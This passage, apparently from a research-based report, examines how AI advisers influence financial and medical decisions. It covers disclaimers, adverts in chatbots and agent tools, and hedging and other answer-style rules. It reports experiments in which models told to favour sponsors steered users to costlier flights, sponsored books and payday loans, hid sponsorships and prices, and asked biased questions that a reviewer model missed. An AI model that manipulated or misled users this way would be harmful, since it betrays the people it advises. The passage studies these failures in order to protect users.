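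None of the three warnings eliminated misplaced confidence. Across all the groups, people's confidence in their answers to the logic questions rose more after a wrong decision about whether to trust the model than after a right one. Leaving out the final answer also slowed people down. On the jars, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice stage, relative to their first attempt, as people who saw no warning.

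The participants saw only four pieces of advice in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues expect the effect of a fixed disclaimer to fade as people get used to it, which safety researchers call alarm fatigue. They suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users.

Later trials of general warnings have been less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT to diagnose cases. A notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much they followed its advice. Spearing and colleagues tested a measure that directed people's attention to the source of the information. It made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims, so people can evidently accept that a model makes mistakes without doubting the answer they are reading.

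More specific information seems to work better. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, and in three tasks this helped them catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately. Such descriptions give people a reason to check some answers more than others. An operator could tell users, for example, that the assistant often gets loan insurance exclusions for contract workers wrong.

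Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers in the studies reviewed, while explanations on their own increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues think sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. They caution that few studies have tested targeted warnings. Most also recorded only whether people followed the advice, so the results don't show whether people missed a warning or noticed it and tried but failed to check the answer.

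Todkar (2026) suggests in *The Transparency Trap* that disclaimers may backfire by making a model seem honest about its limits. This idea is based on a few written comments from a survey in which 52 respondents gave 378 ratings of short advisory texts. One respondent wrote that their confidence rose because the model seemed aware of its limitations.

The survey is too small to show whether this happens often. Its ratings are also hard to interpret, because respondents who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 from those who saw one in a banner at the top. The disclaimer's placement had no significant effect.

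### Fewer medical disclaimers

Disclaimers largely disappeared from medical answers while researchers debated whether they work. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin). They searched the output for phrases telling users that it was not professional medical advice.

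| Type of model | Earlier output with a disclaimer | Output with a disclaimer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Models that interpret images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

By 2025 most of the models gave no disclaimers. The figures do not show that the answers had become more dangerous. A search for stock phrases would probably miss a specific instruction to go to hospital, which is more useful to a patient than a reminder that the model is not a doctor. It would also miss any permanent notice a website displays outside the answer.

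Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers back, but adapted to the clinical context of each answer. Such disclaimers are most clearly justified when the user is new to the tool, cannot judge the answer, and would be badly hurt by a mistake. A person who uploads a photograph of a mole may not realise that no clinician has looked at it, and a disclaimer can correct that in one sentence that takes almost no time to read. As models become more fluent, readers have fewer reasons apart from a disclaimer to doubt them.

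Restoring the disclaimers of 2022 would not necessarily achieve much. A warning on a quarter of answers could be very informative if it appeared mainly on the wrong ones, but we cannot learn whether it did by counting phrases. Warnings on only 1% of answers would hardly help, even if every one fell on a wrong answer. If 10% of all answers were wrong, 9.1% of those without a warning would still be wrong.

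## What happens when an AI adviser is paid to sell

Companies that run AI assistants increasingly earn money from adverts and shopping, which gives them a conflict of interest when a user asks what to buy. The largest say they keep adverts separate from answers. Experiments suggest what could happen if an operator told the model to promote a product.

### Adverts beside the answer

On 9 February, OpenAI (2026) announced the first adverts in ChatGPT, in a test limited to logged-in American adults using the free version or Go, a low-priced subscription. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and adverts were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Free users can turn the adverts off, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* reports that they then get fewer messages a day.

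At first, OpenAI kept adverts in ChatGPT away from sensitive topics such as health. In August, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that the company now allowed some health and finance adverts and had changed its rules four times since March. Somebody who asks ChatGPT about a loan could therefore see an advert for a financial product under the reply.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a language model reads the conversation and an auction decides which adverts to show. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes this as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In a typical auction of this kind, an insurer might bid $3 a click with a relevance score of 0.5, and a comparison site $2 with a score of 0.9. The comparison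 site wins, because its weighted bid is 1.8 (2 × 0.9) and the insurer's is 1.5 (3 × 0.5). It pays $1.67 a click, the lowest bid that would have matched the insurer (1.5 / 0.9).

Adverts were still uncommon when Lurie and colleagues audited ChatGPT in 2026. They recorded 3,602 adverts across 127,801 American conversations, so at most 2.8% contained one (*CHO-Bench*, 2026). The adverts appeared below the reply, separate from its text. OpenAI has since begun showing them while users wait for a response too, according to *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026).

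Other companies have made different choices. In May 2026, Qiu and Mei found that Microsoft's Copilot put adverts below its answers, while Google could put them above, below and, in some markets, within its AI search summaries. Perplexity let Americans buy products in the chat but said that advertisers could not pay to have their products included. OpenAI and Microsoft had also built checkouts into their assistants. Anthropic said that Claude would carry no adverts or paid product placements.

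### Adverts that only the agent sees

An AI agent that shops for someone may read adverts that its user never sees. Agents often get information from outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for paid items in these services' responses. They found evidence of advertising on only 579 of 101,363 openly accessible services (0.57%), though services that require a login may differ.

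Most of the adverts were poorly labelled. Of the 6,499 the researchers collected, 9.3% carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 42.2% gave none of the five kinds of information they looked for, such as the advertiser's name or why the item had appeared. About 65% of the links hid their destination. When the researchers changed a query from a general question to one about buying, the adverts often changed but the labelling did not improve.

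Even a clear label may not reach the user, because the model receives it as text and can leave it out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They propose marking each paid item in a standard field that the user's app can display regardless of what the model writes. Such a field might also affect the agent's choice. They cite experiments in which a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to pick a product, although the effect was weaker when the agent was told in its instructions that it worked for a booking platform.

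### An incentive inside the answer

Suppose a contract worker asks about loan insurance and gets an accurate answer that names the exclusions, with an insurer's advert underneath. The worker can ignore the advert and still have good advice. But if the operator earns commission and the model leaves out the exclusions, the selling happens within the advice, so the worker can't ignore it as they could the advert.

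Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference that an intervention makes to the chance of somebody being recommended, or choosing, a product:

influence = P(product, with the intervention) − P(product, without it)

The intervention may be an advert, an instruction to the model or a change in its training. If 30% of borrowers would buy the insurance after a neutral answer and 50% would buy it after an answer written to sell, the intervention's influence is 20 percentage points. An increase in purchases is not necessarily harmful, because some of the extra buyers may benefit from the cover.

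OpenAI says adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) partly supports this, reporting that the software choosing adverts runs separately from the software writing replies. Even with this separation, a company that earns more from conversations about shopping could still train its model to encourage them. Detecting this would require comparing answers from otherwise identical systems with and without the commercial incentive, because an audit of where adverts appear cannot reveal it.

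### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 books and chose one to receive. The software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored, so people choosing freely would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

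One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Everyone else talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which have since had successors. In one chat group, sponsored books came first but the model described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books. They warned one of these groups in advance and labelled the sponsored books. In another, they told the model to hide what it was doing.

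| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Persuasion, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasion, with intent hidden | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

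Putting sponsored books first in the chat made little difference compared with search, but persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices to about 61%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The five models did not differ reliably, so the result does not depend on one company's product.

The warning and label may have helped a little, but the fall in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. The standard errors are consistent with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The researchers also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, so the comparison is slightly weaker than one within a single experiment. Even a 12-point drop would leave sponsored choices at more than twice the rate expected by chance.

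The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most people scored zero. In the ordinary persuasion group, only 22.3% reported any bias, but the books they named were usually sponsored (80.1%). Even in the group that saw sponsorship labels, the average score was 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books were labelled but did not recognise the chatbot's arguments for them as a sales pitch.

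The model mostly steered people through emphasis. It wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the alternatives, praised it more, and more often tied it to the reader's tastes. It also added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. It rarely made false claims that the catalogue could disprove. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model talked down the alternatives, even more than when it praised the sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the model chose its own tactics and may have used different ones with different people.

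A model could mislead in the same way about a risky loan, by attaching true warnings to the safer alternatives. A reader might take those warnings as evidence that the adviser is honest.

After choosing, people could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues took this as a sign that persuasion produced real conviction. This is weak evidence, because most people in every group chose the dollar over a book that cost $7.40 on average in the catalogue. They may not have cared much which book they got.

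When the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored and let people choose again, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. People in the warned group changed their minds as much as the others, which suggests that the warning left out something they considered important.

The experiment used free books, which are a poor substitute for mortgages. People might examine a mortgage more carefully, but they would also find it harder to judge. Sponsored books were no worse on average than the rest, so the experiment measures how far a model can redirect a choice, not how much money people lose as a result.

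### Dearer flights and payday loans

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up 23 models as booking assistants and told them that the company favoured certain airlines. The instruction encouraged the models to promote those airlines but did not require it. A customer then asked them to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other.

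Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. On average, they recommended it to 64% of customers whose messages suggested they were well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer.

In a second test, the customer asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. The models often brought up the sponsored flight anyway. GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of cases. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, journey times or stops, but some models left out the sponsored flight's price, and many did not mention that the flight was sponsored. In a third test, a person in serious financial trouble asked for help from a model instructed to promote payday lenders.

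| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Left out its price | Left out the sponsorship | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 0% | 37% | At least 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 24% | 69% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 3% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 0% | 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0% | 98% | 0% to 1% |

The two middle columns cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight when the user had not asked about it. Another model, GPT-4o, helped classify the replies, so small differences between models mean little.

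The payday loan results are the most worrying. The models were instructed to promote the lenders only when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", and a high-cost loan was likely to make the person's position worse. Nine of the ten models still suggested one in at least 60% of replies. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, which shows that a model can protect the user despite such an instruction. Yet the same model almost never disclosed the airline sponsorship. Operators therefore cannot assume that a model that refuses to sell a harmful product will also disclose a sponsorship.

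The researchers also varied the commission and told the models how much money the customer had. They fitted this formula to the recommendations:

P(dearer flight) = σ(α + β × (cheaper price − dearer price) / wealth + γ × commission)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The term α is the model's general tendency to favour the sponsored flight, β is the weight it gives to the customer's money, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. A $300 price difference between the flights is 75% of the wealth of a customer with $400, but only 0.15% for one with $200,000.

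Most models adjusted their recommendations somewhat to the customer's wealth. They responded less consistently to the size of the commission, perhaps partly because some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that the rate could hardly rise. When customers could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average.

Better instructions helped with many models but not all. Even when Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the more expensive flight more than 90% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which reran the flight test on twelve models, found that customers could largely counteract the promotion by briefly asking for a comparison table.

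The percentages in the table show that a mild instruction from an operator was enough to make many widely used models act against the customer's interests. They apply only to assistants that have been told to sell, and they do not describe what a traveller would find today, because newer models have replaced all five in the table.

### Steering through questions

An adviser can also influence a choice before recommending anything, by choosing which questions to ask. Alliance & Leicester's advisers, for example, asked customers about leaving an inheritance and then used the answer to justify life cover. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether an AI shopping assistant could do something similar.

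In one of Li's examples, two pairs of headphones have the same battery life. Pair B is more comfortable, while pair A is cheaper and much better on a third quality. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A buyer who cares most about the third quality may truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant then recommends pair B. On Li's scale of how well a product suits the buyer, B scores 0.525 for this buyer and A scores 0.760. Another buyer, who cares most about comfort, gives the same answer and is better off with B (0.801 against 0.530).

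Li ran 40 cases with simulated buyers who answered honestly. One model asked the question, and a separate model made the recommendation without information about which product was sponsored.

| Instruction to the model asking the question | Sponsored product recommended |
|---|---|
| Ask about a useful difference | 40% |
| The platform gains from one product, but stay helpful | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsor's strength and omit its rival's | 70% |

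The biased question left the buyer worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. Merely mentioning the commercial interest changed no recommendations, so the experiment gives no evidence that models ask biased questions by themselves. The buyers and their preferences were artificial, and all the products followed one simple pattern.

Li had another model review 20 of the conversations with biased questions. It rated every recommendation as consistent with what the buyer had said, but also flagged that the questions had missed an important trade-off. A reviewer who checks only whether the advice fits the client's answers would therefore miss the problem. For loan insurance, the reviewer also needs to check whether the assistant asked about the borrower's contract and health.

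### Building the incentive into training

All three experiments put the incentive in the model's instructions. Wu and colleagues point out that a company could also build it into the reward used in training. With the formula for preference training, even a small reward for sales could have a large effect. Suppose two products are equally good, the original model recommends each half the time, and the company adds 0.2 to the reward whenever the model recommends the sponsored one. If the penalty weight β is 0.1, the odds of the sponsored recommendation become

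1 × exp(0.2 / 0.1) = 7.4 to 1

so the trained model recommends it 88% of the time. The bonus is only about half the reward gap that a 60% preference among raters would create.

A company might unintentionally train an AI adviser to mislead customers by rewarding completed purchases, on the reasonable theory that people buy what they like. But if customers cannot tell a good policy from a bad one, the reward would also favour whatever wording makes them stop asking about exclusions. Liang and colleagues found a similar problem in a shopping experiment when training rewarded immediate satisfaction. Rewarding purchases that customers still value a year later would be safer, although even a year may be too short to reveal a bad insurance sale.

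### How this compares with selling on commission

When a model sells on commission, its operator receives the money. The operator can change the advice only by changing the model's instructions or training.

The size of the commission may also affect an AI model's advice less than a human's. A mortgage broker whose pay rose with the borrower's interest rate had a clear reason to push more expensive loans. In the flight test, many models promoted the sponsor heavily regardless of the commission's size. If that holds for real products, capping commissions would improve an AI model's advice less than a human's, although it would still weaken the operator's reason to tell the model to promote a sponsor.

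Human and AI sellers both tend not to disclose the payment. Susan Plevin's lender and broker never told her that they kept most of her insurance premium, and the models that brought up a sponsored flight left out the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Disclosure might work better from a machine, because people may feel less pressure to please it than they felt with the advisers in the dice experiments. But the warning and label had little effect in the book experiment, so this pressure cannot be the only reason people follow advice after a disclosure.

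A bank has to train and pay hundreds of staff to sell in a certain way, and some will refuse or do it badly, whereas the operator of an AI adviser can change every conversation the same day by adding one sentence to the system prompt. The harm is therefore potentially larger, but also easier to investigate. The Financial Services Authority had to infer Alliance & Leicester's practices from training notes and a sample of 100 calls. A regulator with access to an AI adviser could read its instructions, ask it the same question a thousand times with and without the sentence about the sponsor, and count how often the recommendation changed.

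## Which ways of writing an answer protect the user

An operator can add a sentence to an AI adviser's system prompt that protects the user, just as one sentence there can make the adviser push products. The protective sentence might tell the model to name the main risk first, or to ask about the user's job before recommending anything. Such rules about how a model words or orders its answer are called style constraints. Researchers have tested some of them on people and others only on models. For a few, the best evidence comes from studies of mortgage forms and payday-loan envelopes.

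### Hedging only where the answer is unreliable

A model can protect users by expressing doubt when its answer is likely to be wrong and speaking plainly otherwise. This shows them which answers to check, unlike a disclaimer attached to every answer.

In the best-known experiment on hedging, *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which was right half the time. For two groups, the researchers added hedges to half of the answers at random, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was wrong.

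| What people saw | Correct, all questions | Correct where the AI was right | Correct where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but…" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but…" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges improved accuracy, but people without the AI still did at least as well. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. Part of the benefit may have come from general caution, since people in the first-person group answered 43.6% of questions correctly when the AI's wrong answer had no hedge, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw hedges.

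General caution is useful when the adviser is wrong half the time, but less so with a better one. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.7 points when the AI was right. If p is the share of wrong answers, a random hedge breaks even when

8.4 × p = 3.7 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 31%. These differences are small and come from an exploratory analysis. If they hold, random hedging would do more harm than good in an assistant that is wrong one time in ten.

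Hedging also made people less willing to use the system. With first-person hedges, their average willingness fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. One participant called the system "very non-committal", and another thought it hedged "to absolve it of responsibility".

The wording of a hedge also affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's". A model that varies its hedges for style may therefore change people's decisions by accident.

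Hedges work better when they appear on the answers that are wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of someone directing an AI model to place puzzle pieces. Most could not see the board and had to judge from the model's message whether it had chosen the right piece. With the model's usual messages, people accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to each message, and a hedge to the moves they knew were wrong. With these changes, people accepted only 36% of wrong moves but still accepted 74% of right ones.

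A model in everyday use does not have the researchers' answer key, so Poelitz and colleagues also tested hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to mistakes. Given one right move and one wrong move, its uncertainty was higher for the wrong one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People deferred to these hedges without making better decisions, and the researchers conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

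Telling models to hedge when unsure helps some much more than others. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used human ratings of hedged sentences to estimate how confident an answer sounds, then compared this with accuracy on short factual questions. The instruction cut the average gap between the two from 54 to 20 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-5's gap stayed at about 47. Both models have since had successors.

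### Training a model to express doubt accurately

Developers can also train a model to hedge without being asked. Tao and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B answer each question ten times and treated disagreement among its answers as a sign of doubt. They then trained it on sentences hedged in proportion to that doubt. The gap between how confident it sounded and how often it was right fell from 44 to 28 points on one set of questions, but only from 78 to 76 on a harder set.

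A more elaborate method comes from Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. The model gives a confidence score for each sentence it writes, and the researchers compare this with its internal confidence, judged by how consistently it repeats an answer. A sentence counts as faithful if the two figures are close, and F is the share of faithful sentences in an answer. The model also has to predict F, and the accuracy of its prediction is

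Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)²

Suppose an answer about an insurance policy has three sentences, with stated confidence of 90%, 80% and 60% and internal confidence of 88%, 75% and 30%. If a sentence counts as faithful when its two figures are within ten points of each other, the first two sentences are faithful and F is 0.67. A model that predicted an F of 0.9 gets a Z of 0.95, while one that predicted 0.2 gets 0.78.

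Training favours faithful answers. If an answer is more faithful than the average of the model's other attempts, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z, which gives extra weight to answers whose faithfulness the model judged well. A second model then turns the scores into ordinary hedges.

| Model | Faithfulness score, from 0 to 1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
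| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same training without Z | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full method | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, same training without Z | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B, full method | 0.83 | 57% |

Even with a prompt designed to help them, much larger models scored lower on faithfulness (0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). The small models' scores barely changed when the second model put their confidence into words (0.82 and 0.83).

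This is good evidence that training can make a model's wording match its internal confidence, though that confidence may still be misplaced. People who rated the hedged answers for Liu and colleagues found them more natural and helpful than those from an earlier method. The researchers did not test whether the hedges improved anyone's decisions.

### Numbers instead of "unlikely"

A model following this rule would write "about 12 in 100 borrowers pay this charge" instead of "you're unlikely to pay this charge". The borrower can compare 12% with the 5% threshold at which the loan in the earlier example stops being worthwhile, but "unlikely" could describe a risk above or below 5%.

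People interpret such words differently. Tao and colleagues note that readers could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence or 70%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested how 19 models put numbers on 11 expressions, and their answers largely agreed with those in 20 studies of people. A few models, however, did no better than chance when converting between words and numbers in both directions.

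A model can know what a word means and still use it poorly. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collected interpretations of 115 expressions from more than 300 people and used them to score models' hedges. The hedges generally indicated a model's uncertainty less well than the best alternative methods did.

An assistant that prints a probability as a number avoids the errors models make when they put it into words. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues had models do this, GPT-5.4's choices were within 8 percentage points of an expert scale on average, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. The errors tended to overstate the probability, which would cause needless alarm if the event were a flood or a cancer. When asked how certain the estimate itself was, every model, including GPT-5.4, kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain".

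The best evidence that numbers change decisions comes from payday lending, where showing the cost in dollars on envelopes reduced borrowing by about 11%. No language model was involved, so this evidence supports the rule only by analogy.

Scores for the model's confidence in its answer are less promising. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer medical questions with help from a model that was wrong half the time. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, and some saw uncertain words highlighted.

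None of these displays reliably improved accuracy. Scores for each step led people to check less themselves, and highlighting made them agree with the model more. Bo and colleagues had found that highlighting made people reject more advice, so its effect is hard to predict.

The main danger of this rule is false precision. A model with no data can still write "3%", and a reader is likely to take that more seriously than "unlikely". The rule should therefore require the model to give a source for the figure or state that it has no source.

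### Questions before a recommendation

An adviser who does not know that a borrower is on a fixed-term contract cannot warn them that the insurance may exclude them. Asking about the user's circumstances first should therefore make advice more suitable, but models seldom ask questions unprompted. In the puzzle task, they asked for clarification after only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions.

However, people check an answer less carefully after the assistant has asked them questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Two of every three plans broke a stated requirement, for example by allowing two weeks for delivery.

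| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but did not trust the assistant more in general. They accepted 60% of faulty plans when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a topic feels settled once the assistant has discussed it. The plan also reflected people's answers on those topics, so the researchers cannot tell whether being asked questions or getting a personalized plan made people less careful.

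By a rough calculation from these figures, questions have to prevent at least a quarter of faulty plans to leave people no worse off. If 20% of plans are faulty, people who get no questions accept about 8 bad plans in every 100 (20 × 0.39). People who get questions accept the same number when 15% of plans are faulty (15 × 0.52).

The clarifying questions in this experiment could not prevent any harm, because they concerned taste and the brief already contained every requirement. Questions about a borrower's contract and medical history could prevent far more than a quarter of it. In Bakshi and colleagues' tests of investment advice, one clarifying question removed nearly all of the unwanted change in the recommendation, although the clients were simulated.

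Zheng and colleagues recommend that the system recheck its answer on the topics it asked about, since users are least likely to catch mistakes there. In an emergency, such as crushing chest pain, the system should tell the user to call an ambulance before it asks any questions.

### Options compared before one is endorsed

Comparing the options first makes it harder for a model to hide a better alternative. The most striking result for any of these rules comes from *Just Ask for a Table*, which repeated Wu and colleagues' sponsored-flight tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight again cost about twice as much as a rival with a similar schedule. The researchers added one of four short requests to the customer's message and ran each version 100 times per model.

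| Request from the customer | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

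The table request cut sponsored recommendations to 1% or less in eleven of the twelve models. The exception, IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro, still made them 8% of the time.

The customer's request for a table worked better than an instruction from the operator. Telling GPT-4o in its system prompt to act only for the customer cut sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the request for a table cut them to zero.

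The starting figure of 46.9% depends on which model classified the replies. Two other classifiers gave 65% and 71% for the same replies. The researchers also fixed three faults in their first attempt, one of which had made the rate look like 4.7%. The effect of the table request is more certain, because all three classifiers gave a rate between 1.0% and 1.9% with it.

The effect of the table itself is less clear, because the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone cut the rate to 2.4% in the open models. Choosing by price works when two flights are otherwise alike, but it would be a poor way to choose insurance, since the cheapest policy may have the most exclusions.

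The study also repeated the test in which a person in financial distress asks for help and the operator wants to promote payday lenders. The ten open models promoted them in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models in all 200. The software counted any mention of a lender as promotion, even a negative one, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the figures by less than 2%.

The researchers did not test their four requests on this case. They argue that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would help, because someone in distress is in no position to shop around and the harm comes from taking a payday loan at all, since all of them are expensive.

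They conclude that safety training is the only remaining control, but the operator could also remove the instruction. Training can evidently work, though, since Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested a payday lender in the original test.

The value of a comparison depends on the options in it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two best candidate answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. A comparison of loans should therefore include the options of not borrowing and of asking existing creditors for more time.

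### The main downside first

An answer should state the most important drawback before the recommendation, so that the user reads it before deciding. Many buyers of payment protection insurance learned of the main drawback from paperwork they read after buying.

The support for this order comes by analogy from American mortgage forms. A prototype form that put all the main costs on its first page helped far more people notice the charge for optional insurance. But the prototype also had different wording and less clutter, so the study does not show how much the order mattered.

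The model also has to choose which downside to put first, and a reasonable choice is the loss with the largest expected cost. The 12% chance of a £2,000 charge has an expected cost of £240, so it should come before a 0.1% chance of losing £20,000, which has an expected cost of £20. Leading with the most frightening possibility would cause false alarms. But the larger loss may still be the main downside for a user who could not survive it.

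Stating the danger first does not correct a bad judgement. In several emergencies, ChatGPT Health mentioned the danger and then explained it away, and it could have done the same if the danger had come first. An operator could also apply the rule to only some options, as the models selling books did when they attached caveats mainly to books that were not sponsored. The rule should therefore cover every option the model discusses.

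### No all-clear without the facts

If an assistant following this rule had not seen the exclusions, it would tell the borrower which fact was missing and how to find it, rather than saying "you're covered."

Instructions alone may not prevent false reassurance. In Fadurudeen's small weather test, telling the assistant to admit that it could not see official alerts did not reduce false reassurance, but giving it the alerts did. *SIM-UT*, also a small test, reports more success in getting triage chatbots to keep correct warnings when simulated patients played down their symptoms.

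The rule becomes harmful if the assistant never gives an all-clear. Suppose 100 borrowers ask about the loan with the £2,000 charge. Ninety have a 2% risk of paying the charge and would gain an average of £60 each by taking the loan, while ten have a 12% risk and would lose an average of £140 each. An assistant that deters all 100 saves the ten £1,400 in total but costs the ninety £5,400. It would do better to ask a question that separates the two groups, then tell the ninety plainly that the loan is a reasonable risk.

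### Caveats, comfort and developers' rules

AI developers' published guidance asks for honesty about doubt but also warns against too much caution. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, asked them to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. It added that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" and lists needless caveats among the failings of an over-cautious model. Microsoft's design guidance recommends hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their actual users.

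A model that follows every rule in every answer would be tiresome. Readers may skip an important caveat if it is surrounded by unimportant ones, and someone comparing phone contracts does not need to answer a series of questions first. The rules are most worthwhile when a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse.

They can also make an answer feel cold to a frightened person. Research on back pain suggests that general comfort helps patients cope, so removing it could make coping harder. But a model can be kind without making claims about the risk. "It makes sense that you're worried" acknowledges the fear without implying anything about whether a lump is cancer, whereas "try not to worry" implies that it probably isn't.

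### One answer about loan insurance

Consider again the contract worker with back trouble who asks whether to buy loan insurance. The assistant first asks when the contract ends, whether the borrower has had treatment for their back, and what the policy excludes. Suppose the contract ends in eight months, the borrower saw a physiotherapist last year, and the lender has quoted £21.25 a month for five years but has not supplied the policy document. An answer that follows all six rules might begin:

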